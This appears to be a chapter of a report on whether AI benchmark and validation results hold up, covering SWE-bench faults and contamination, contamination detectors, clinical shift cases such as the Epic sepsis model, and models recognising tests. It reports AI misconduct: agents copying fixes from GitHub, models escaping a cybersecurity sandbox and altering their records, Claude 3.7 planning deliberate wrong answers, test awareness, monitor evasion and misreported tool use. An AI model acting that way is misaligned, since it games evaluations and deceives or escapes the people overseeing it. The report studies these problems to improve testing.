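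OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features missing from the task description. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks they found number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500.

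OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to check three other models for contamination: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task and its reference fix, and had 15 turns to elicit details that the other model could have learned only from training. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini supplied the details of a task and its fix from an identification number alone.

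The faulty tests made such memorization more useful. One task required an "edit_only" setting that its description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A capable programmer who had not seen that version would probably have failed. OpenAI did not publish the number of contaminated tasks, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting those tasks.

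### Trouble with the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's probe had found less contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Five months later the company withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

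*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, so 480 is not a count of tasks with wrong answers. In 141 cases the tests required something that the instructions never stated, and in 34 they failed to check the work properly. An earlier forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, audited 100 random tasks and found that overly lenient tests were the most common fault. Overly strict tests make a model look worse than it is and lenient ones make it look better, so when a benchmark contains both, a buyer cannot tell whether the total score is too high or too low.

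Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks in the repaired version. Dan and colleagues warn that the fixes were public before any of the models they tested were released, so the score may still include some memorised answers.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that can run commands or search the web can find an answer without having learned it in training. The original SWE-bench Pro sometimes allowed this. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the software package for a task could contain the project's later history, including the real fix, which an agent could read with an ordinary command. Agents could also find fixes online. While preparing the new version, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed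 only 237 of them. So it could do about two-thirds of those tasks without copying, but its original score didn't show which ones.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes degrees of this problem in agents that search the web. A search may turn up the name of the benchmark, background that narrows down the answer, or the question and answer together. Finding information is contamination when the score is supposed to measure some ability other than searching, but not when searching is the job, as it would be for an assistant the hospital buys to look up drug interactions.

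Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a benchmark's makers can't rule this out in advance, because it depends on what one model did in one run. Whoever reports the score must isolate the system and read the record of its actions. Isolation can fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test with relaxed safeguards broke out of their restricted environment and into another company's systems. Investigators disagree about whether the break-in reached the answers, and the models' own records were unreliable because they had been altered.

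### How detectors work and how often they fail

Most methods for detecting contamination in training use the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text. High confidence in a passage may therefore mean that the model trained on it, or just that the passage is easy to predict. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), researchers can hardly ever tell whether a model trained on one particular item, though they have a better chance with a whole data set.

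*LLM dataset inference* compares the model's confidence on a suspect set, such as the questions in a benchmark, with its confidence on similar text that it has certainly not seen. It combines several measures of confidence across a thousand or more texts and tests whether chance could explain the difference. When auditors have no unseen text, *Post-hoc dataset inference* uses another model to write some. *CoDeC* shows the model another example from the same data set before each item. The example usually raises confidence on unfamiliar material, so if confidence falls on most items, the model has probably seen the data.

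*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested the three methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the researchers knew what the developers had used for training. Of 335 checks, 201 (60 per cent) gave the correct answer.

LLM dataset inference did well when good comparison text was available. On four collections from the Pile, a documented body of training text, it was right in 28 of 32 checks. But it wrongly reported that three versions of the model OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks. The comparison text was the benchmarks' own test questions, which may differ from the practice questions in difficulty or style, and the method cannot distinguish such differences from the effects of training. It also detected no training in seven medical models that had learned from questions in the style of the American medical licensing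 examination.

Post-hoc dataset inference was right in only 12 of the 32 checks on the Pile. Benchmarks are too small to train a convincing imitator, so the method mostly detected the difference between real and artificial text. With far more data, it was right in 23. CoDeC flagged all 32 sets, including the 16 that the models had not seen, because it responds to familiar kinds of text as well as to familiar items. Zarzecki and colleagues used standard settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. But they had the advantage of knowing the correct answers, which an auditor of a commercial model would not know. The difficulty extends beyond text. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) tried five signals on forecasting models, and none detected the training data.

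### When detection is possible

In August 2026, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out when any such method could succeed. Suppose a model has seen a share α (alpha) of the m questions in a benchmark. Let e be the difference between a detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. If the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the smallest share that the detector will find 80 per cent of the time is roughly

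α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

With 500 questions, as in SWE-bench Verified, and a detector with e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share is 22 per cent. To detect a share of 5 per cent, the auditor would need nearly 10,000 questions. With e = 0.1 and 500 questions, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so the detector could not reach that reliability even if the model had seen every question. If training leaves no trace in the behaviour the auditor can observe, no detector of this kind can work.

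A report of "no evidence of contamination" is therefore worth little unless the auditor also states how much contamination the method could have detected. The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, the sizes were wrong in all nine cases that had passed their validity checks, and they had to simulate the actual test instead. Estimating e also requires examples known to be in the model's training data and others known not to be, which outsiders can seldom get for a commercial model.

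### What an outsider needs to know

A test is held out only if its data were not used in training, and the model's behaviour is often poor evidence of whether they were. A hospital that relies on a published score therefore needs either the provenance of everything the developer used for training or a test created after the developer finished the model. Zarzecki and colleagues also regard documented provenance as the most reliable basis for claiming that a test was held out, with statistical detection as a supplement.

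Checking where the training data came from can show that a published result is genuine. This is a limited reason to inspect the data, because a hospital can do without that check if it runs its own test on new X-rays.

A recently written test may still be based on old material. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports, which a model could answer from memorized reports. A question may also call for a prediction of an event that had already happened when the developer trained the model. The test must also be newer than every part of the system, including later updates, for which the buyer often has only the developer's word.

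*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. This would help a buyer judge a public score, although the leak checks would have the weaknesses described above.

### Keeping tests fresh

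A *private test* is one whose questions the owner never publishes. This keeps them out of training data, but buyers can't inspect the questions and have to trust the owner. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. Private questions also become less useful over time, because every reported score reveals a little about them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The owner can limit the number of attempts or give less detailed feedback, but then developers learn less from each test.

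*Newly written tests* avoid the problem of public fixes. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote original programming tasks so that no reference solutions would be public. The main drawback is the skilled labour required. Just checking the disputed tasks in SWE-bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours, and OpenAI calls private authorship by experts "resource-intensive". New questions can also follow familiar patterns. Angulo and colleagues note that models with high scores on new word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause, so test writers should include such variations too.

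A *time-split test* uses only material that appeared after the developer froze the model. One example is LiveBench, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which draws its questions from recent sources. The organisers have to keep collecting and checking new questions, because today's test may be in the training data of next year's model. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare. Recht's team followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, yet models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new test, so a drop between two editions may only mean that the questions got harder. To measure progress, the organisers must run the old and new models on the same edition.

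A time-split test is simpler for the hospital. The hospital can test the system on X-rays it takes after delivery, as long as it doesn't also use them to choose between versions. The main expense is paying radiologists to label the X-rays.

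## From the test set to the place of use

Even a fresh, large and correctly labelled test of the pneumonia classifier can mislead a buyer if the seller ran it at another hospital. The buyer's hospital may have a different mix of patients, its staff and machines may record patients' condition differently, and it may use a different standard for a right answer.

### Three kinds of shift

The mix of patients covers how many are ill and how ill they are. A specialist chest clinic might find pneumonia on 20 per cent of its X-rays and an emergency department on 5 per cent. The clinic's patients may also have advanced disease that is easy to see, so the classifier would catch a larger share of cases there than among patients with faint, early signs.

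Recording the same patient in a different way changes the system's input. A portable X-ray machine may produce a blurrier image than a fixed one. Systems that read health records have a similar problem if nurses at one hospital enter blood pressure every hour and nurses at another enter it only when a patient worries them.

The right answer for a given input can also change, which machine learning researchers call *concept shift*. The seller may have counted a case as pneumonia whenever a radiologist reported it, while the buyer also requires a laboratory result. Or the link between image and disease may change, as when a new virus causes shadows that used to indicate something else.

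If a hospital's mix of ill and healthy patients differs from the test set's, it can sometimes adjust the scores by calculation. To do this, it has to know what share of its patients are ill and have reason to think that sensitivity and specificity will stay the same. After a change of scanner, it has to test the system again on the new images. If its standard for the right answer differs from the test set's, it has to relabel the cases before the scores are of much use.

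The mix alone can make a great difference. Take a classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom 20 per cent are ill. It flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and, wrongly, 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 alarms are right, or 69 per cent. If only 2 per cent are ill, it flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Now 18 of 116 alarms are right, about 16 per cent. In general,

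share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where *prevalence* is the share of patients who are ill. Statisticians call the result the *positive predictive value*. The classifier is no worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in the second group, and its overall accuracy is 90 per cent in both. To make 69 per cent of its alarms right at the lower prevalence, its specificity would have to rise to about 99.2 per cent.

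This classifier would only just meet the hospital's performance claim. But with pneumonia on 5 per cent of X-rays, only 32 per cent of its alarms would be right, which is about two false alarms for every real one. A hospital that could not tolerate that many should include a limit on false alarms in its claim.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of a model that did worse in use than in testing is one that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs early treatment. Epic Systems, which sells health-records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

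Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. To measure how well the model's scores separated these stays from the rest, they used the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

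With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians would have needed to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would have sepsis in the next four hours if they re-examined patients each time the score passed 6, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports.

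Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60 per cent of the sepsis patients the model missed. Among the patients it caught, only 183, or 7 per cent of all the sepsis cases, had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have made the most difference for these 183 patients.

Much of the gap between the two AUC figures may come from different definitions of sepsis. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes, which are often inaccurate, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore do well on Epic's test by raising a patient's score after a doctor already suspected sepsis, which is of little use to that doctor. One of the Michigan authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

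Epic disputed the study. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that the company had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, more than ten times Michigan's number. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around Epic's figure, but it doesn't show how well the model works at a hospital that defines sepsis differently. A fairer point in Epic's favour is that each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, so the numbers of alerts and missed cases partly reflect Michigan's choice of 6. But the AUC is calculated across all thresholds, so a different choice would not have raised it.

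Michigan's result did not show how well the model would work at other hospitals either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The formula above implies that a larger share of alarms will be correct where sepsis is more common, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients, which makes the few who are developing sepsis harder to pick out.

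Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They used the same clinical definition of sepsis at every site and, for each site, found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of cases.

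| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's figures, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were about right, and two of the four systems scored above that range.

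The variation is still large enough to matter to a buyer. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. At MetroHealth, the model raised false alerts for only 4 per cent of patients without sepsis, compared with 12 per cent in Oregon. But a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

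Hospitals also differ in how quickly they can get a blood count, and without one the model gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit. This left out 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan, compared with 10 per cent at Emory. The table does not include those patients, so the real system caught less than 60 per cent of all sepsis cases.

A buyer also has to ask what counts as one "prediction". At Emory, 25 per cent of the patients whom the model flagged at least once had sepsis, but only 4 per cent of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. The larger figure matters to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the smaller one to a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest alert.

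### Local validation and silent trials

In a *local validation*, the hospital runs the system on its own past cases and compares the outputs with labels it trusts. This deals with all three kinds of shift, since the patients, the equipment and the definition of the right answer are the hospital's own. It also lets the hospital choose a threshold and estimate how many alarms its staff would face. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend local validation to every hospital that installs the new sepsis model, and note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without it.

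The developer's test is still useful, since it may cover more patients than one hospital could label. But the hospital may not be using the same model that the developer tested. All four health systems had adjusted the sepsis model on their own records, so each was running a slightly different version. Even models trained by an identical procedure can behave differently. The study could not show how the unadjusted model would have performed.

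Testing on past records can make a system look better than it is. A laboratory result filed under 9 a.m. may not have reached the computer until noon, so a test on the finished file would give the model the result three hours early. A *silent trial* avoids this by connecting the system to the live data and storing its outputs where no clinician sees them. The hospital learns whether the data arrive in time and in the right form, and how many alarms would go off on a busy night. A department that takes 100 X-rays a day would need about 40 days to collect the 200 pneumonia cases for its test.

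Testing a model silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors, also prevents the alerts from affecting the labels. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study counts only patients for whom doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case may be counted as sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could run only the old version silently while the new one sent alerts.

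A silent trial, like any comparison of outputs with labels, can't show whether staff would respond to the alarms or whether patients would do better.

Local testing also applies to language models. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to test the whole application through the same access that users have, with its tools, filters and memory in place. A model that occasionally invents a historical fact may invent a refund policy when used as a customer-service assistant. The institute suggests setting pass marks by comparison with the previous version or with human staff, and treating some failures as unacceptable however good the average is. It also recommends isolating the test environment from live systems, which makes a realistic test harder to build.

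### Models that recognise a test

An X-ray classifier gives the same output for an image whether a tester or a doctor supplies it. But a language model can respond to signs of testing in the text, such as an exam-style question or an improbable story. If its behaviour depends on those signs, test results may not hold in real use, even when the tasks are the same.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how much weaker the evidence from testing becomes if an AI system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a company thinks its coding assistant is equally likely to be safe or misaligned, and that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned assistant would pass them all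 with a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. But if a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real work and writes secure code in every test, it is as certain to pass as a safe one, so the chance that the assistant is misaligned stays at one half however many tests the company runs.

A system can behave differently in tests than in use without being conscious or having been built to cheat. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to breed out fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

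They also reproduce the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 during a biology test whose instructions stated that a high score would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers. It then noted in its reasoning that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted correct answers. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have recorded honest behaviour that might not have occurred if the model had not suspected a test.

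Later models often recognise tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported this of Claude Sonnet 4.5, citing Anthropic's own technical report. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. First, they had a separate copy of the model classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Such statements appeared in 27 per cent of runs in one set of tests for scheming and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Third, they looked for reasoning about how somebody would grade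 or oversee the answer, which they call "metagaming". They found it in 62 to 76 per cent of runs in the alignment tests and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

A model may say, when asked, that a mathematics exam is a test, and still solve the problems exactly as it would for a user. Recognizing a test matters more when the test is of conduct, because the model may have learned in training which conduct testers reward. Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested was more common in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations, and was also more often judged to have influenced what the model did.

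The newest models show more test awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of it in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This weakens the measurements, because counting written remarks about testing misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models always recognise tests. OpenAI is more reserved, but in September it added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does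 not establish reliability across settings".

### Replaying real conversations

One response is to build the test from real conversations, so that the model has little to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. They draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, following fixed instructions, checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the developer runs the same checker on real conversations with that model and compares the two rates.

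The test detector labelled 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for conversations from actual use. The method resembles a silent trial because it uses cases from the place of use and no user sees the output.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Across three of the releases, the method's forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a correlation of 0.91 with later rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so any sensible forecast would do well on this measure. Predicting change is harder. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right in 84 per cent of cases. In the 13 cases where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of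 prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right in 12 and the usual test in 7.

For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after that model's release. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. So the method helped most when a new model behaved differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

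The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The model was the same in the replay and in real use, and Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences in the software around it. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

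That machinery is harder to copy for long tasks. An agent that edits code may make hundreds of calls to outside tools, each depending on the state of files and networks at that moment. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' outputs, with access to the original session, a copy of the code at that point, and records of similar calls. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. A model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one chose wrongly 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI was including forecasts from replayed Codex sessions in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

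Even a perfect replay covers only what people asked the old model. Users may give a more capable model new kinds of work, or connect it to tools that did not exist when the conversations took place. The method also replays only a single reply, so it misses how a user and a new model adapt to each other over a conversation, although early trials with several turns did not improve the forecasts. It is also likely to miss rare failures. A replay of one million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a disaster that happens once in 10 million.

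If a checker used both before and after release misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will appear accurate. The checker detects deception by reading the model's reasoning, which may become less revealing in later models.

Privacy limits which conversations can be replayed and who can replay them. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The rates may differ for those users. Outside evaluators usually can't get such conversations at all, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to its release. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent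 data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of comparisons.

An organisation that already runs an assistant is better placed than other outsiders to test a supplier's new model, because it has its users' conversations. If its privacy terms allow, it can replay those conversations through the new model before switching and have its staff judge the replies.

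## What an audit of training data can find

A hospital that tests the pneumonia classifier on its own X-rays still has reason to ask about the images the seller trained it on. The best reason is that a test cannot reveal a fault in the training data if the test data share it. When developers hold back part of their own data for testing, the test cases come from the same places, leave out the same people and carry the same kind of labels as the training cases. If those labels measure the wrong thing, a classifier that reproduces them exactly gets a perfect score.

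In an input audit, the auditor looks for such faults in the data themselves. The auditor checks the data's origin, coverage and labels, then searches for copies and tampering, and records the results.

The effort an audit takes depends more on how rare the fault is than on the size of the collection. An auditor who reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents, at one a minute, will finish in about four working weeks. That sample is large enough to estimate the share of documents written in French to within about one percentage point, whether the collection holds a million documents or a billion. Reading all of a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, which is modest for a current language model, would take one person about 30,000 working years. But if a fault affects only one document in a million, the sample will almost certainly not include it, so the auditor has to search for it by computer and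 must know what to search for.

### Where the data came from

To establish where the data came from, the auditor needs the list of files, the contract or web address for each, and the dates of collection. The most useful result is often a simple table of how many cases with each label came from each source.

Such a table would have exposed a serious problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that many of the training sets combined positive images from one source with negative images from another. They trained similar models on two such pairs of collections.

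| Pair | Collection | Positive X-rays | Negative X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Images from journal articles and websites | 408 | 0 |
| First | One hospital in the United States | 0 | 112,120 |
| Second | Several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | 1,596 | 0 |
| Second | One hospital in Valencia | 0 | 96,270 |

In both pairs, a model could get every answer right by recognising which collection each example came from, without using any sign of disease. It would also score well on a held-out test drawn from the same pair.

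The models did well on held-out images from the collections they were trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested models trained on the first pair of collections on images from the second, the models lost half of their predictive performance. The performance of simpler models also dropped. The two pairs' different standards for a positive case did not explain the drop, which persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

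The researchers then examined which parts of the images the models relied on. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters affected predictions, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect.

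Establishing this fault took both methods. Reading the list of sources raised the suspicion, and testing on images from other sources measured how much harm the fault did. The evidence comes from reconstructed models, because the developers had published instructions for building their models but not the models themselves.

The second pair shows why an auditor should not rely on provenance alone. Its images all came from around Valencia and one research team had published them, so DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer misleading differences. Models trained on it still did badly on the first pair. Confirming where the images came from would not have revealed the problem, but counting labels by collection would have.

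A test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model gains accuracy at both by recognising men. The measured error rate is correct as long as this pattern holds, but the doctor already knows the patient's sex and gains nothing from software that has worked it out.

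*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to automate part of the search. A "detective" is a model trained to separate positive from negative images by a medically irrelevant feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If it does better than guessing, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The method checks only features for which someone has built a detective, so a clean result does not rule out other shortcuts.

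The remedy is to collect the data differently. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating institution supply both positive and negative images. Janizek adds that changing a model's design had little effect on the results, while collecting better data had a large effect.

A program can easily record the address and date of every web page it collects, but an auditor can seldom tell from the address who wrote the page or where they copied it from. Developers also get data from outside suppliers and online communities. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people checking by hand cannot keep up with training sets of this size, and that verifying a supplier's account without seeing the data is still an open problem. They write about legal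 compliance and do not measure the cost of an audit, but an auditor checking performance faces the same obstacles.

### Who and what the data cover

The auditor next compares the training data with the performance claim. The hospital's claim concerns adult emergency patients X-rayed on its own machines, so the auditor needs each patient's age, the department and the type of machine. The auditor then counts the cases in each group and lists the gaps, so that the hospital knows where to test.

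These details are often missing. DeGrave and colleagues want developers to report them routinely, along with how they processed the images, so that specialists can predict which irrelevant differences a model might learn. With web text, an auditor can run a classifier over every document to estimate its language and subject, but usually can't recover facts about the author, such as age or country.

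### What the labels stand for

A label can be wrong because someone applied the definition incorrectly, as when a radiologist overlooks a pneumonia, or because the definition does not match what the buyer wants to know. To find the first kind of mistake, the auditor needs the original cases and a second expert. If a second radiologist re-reads 300 randomly chosen X-rays and disagrees with nine labels, the estimated rate of disagreement is 3 per cent. To check the definition, the auditor needs only a description of what the label records and a clear idea of the system's purpose. This check takes little work and can uncover a fault that affects every case.

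American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that affected millions of people. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. Health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need.

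Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm treated the two groups alike when judged by cost. At the median score, average costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

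The reason was that the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate Black patients' need. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the patients automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

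They also trained new models on the hospital's records, changing only the label. Among patients in the top 3 per cent of scores, 14.1 per cent were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second model would have looked worse on a test of cost prediction, because its highest-scoring patients accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the first.

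This case shows most clearly how a test can share an algorithm's fault. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. A larger test on more recent patients would have missed the fault too. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped either, since the algorithm already predicted their costs well.

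Here, too, the researchers needed both methods. They found the disparity by comparing the system's outputs with patients' illness instead of their cost, and they explained it by examining the label. Anyone who knew that the label was cost could have suspected the fault without seeing patients' records, but could not have known its size. The developer had reasons to choose cost, since the programme existed partly to save money and insurers record costs in detail, whereas no single number measures health. An auditor can point out what a label leaves out, but the buyer has to decide what the system is for.

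Both cases give limited support for auditing. A test could have exposed either fault if someone had known to use images from other hospitals or records of illness. An audit helps by showing which test to run.

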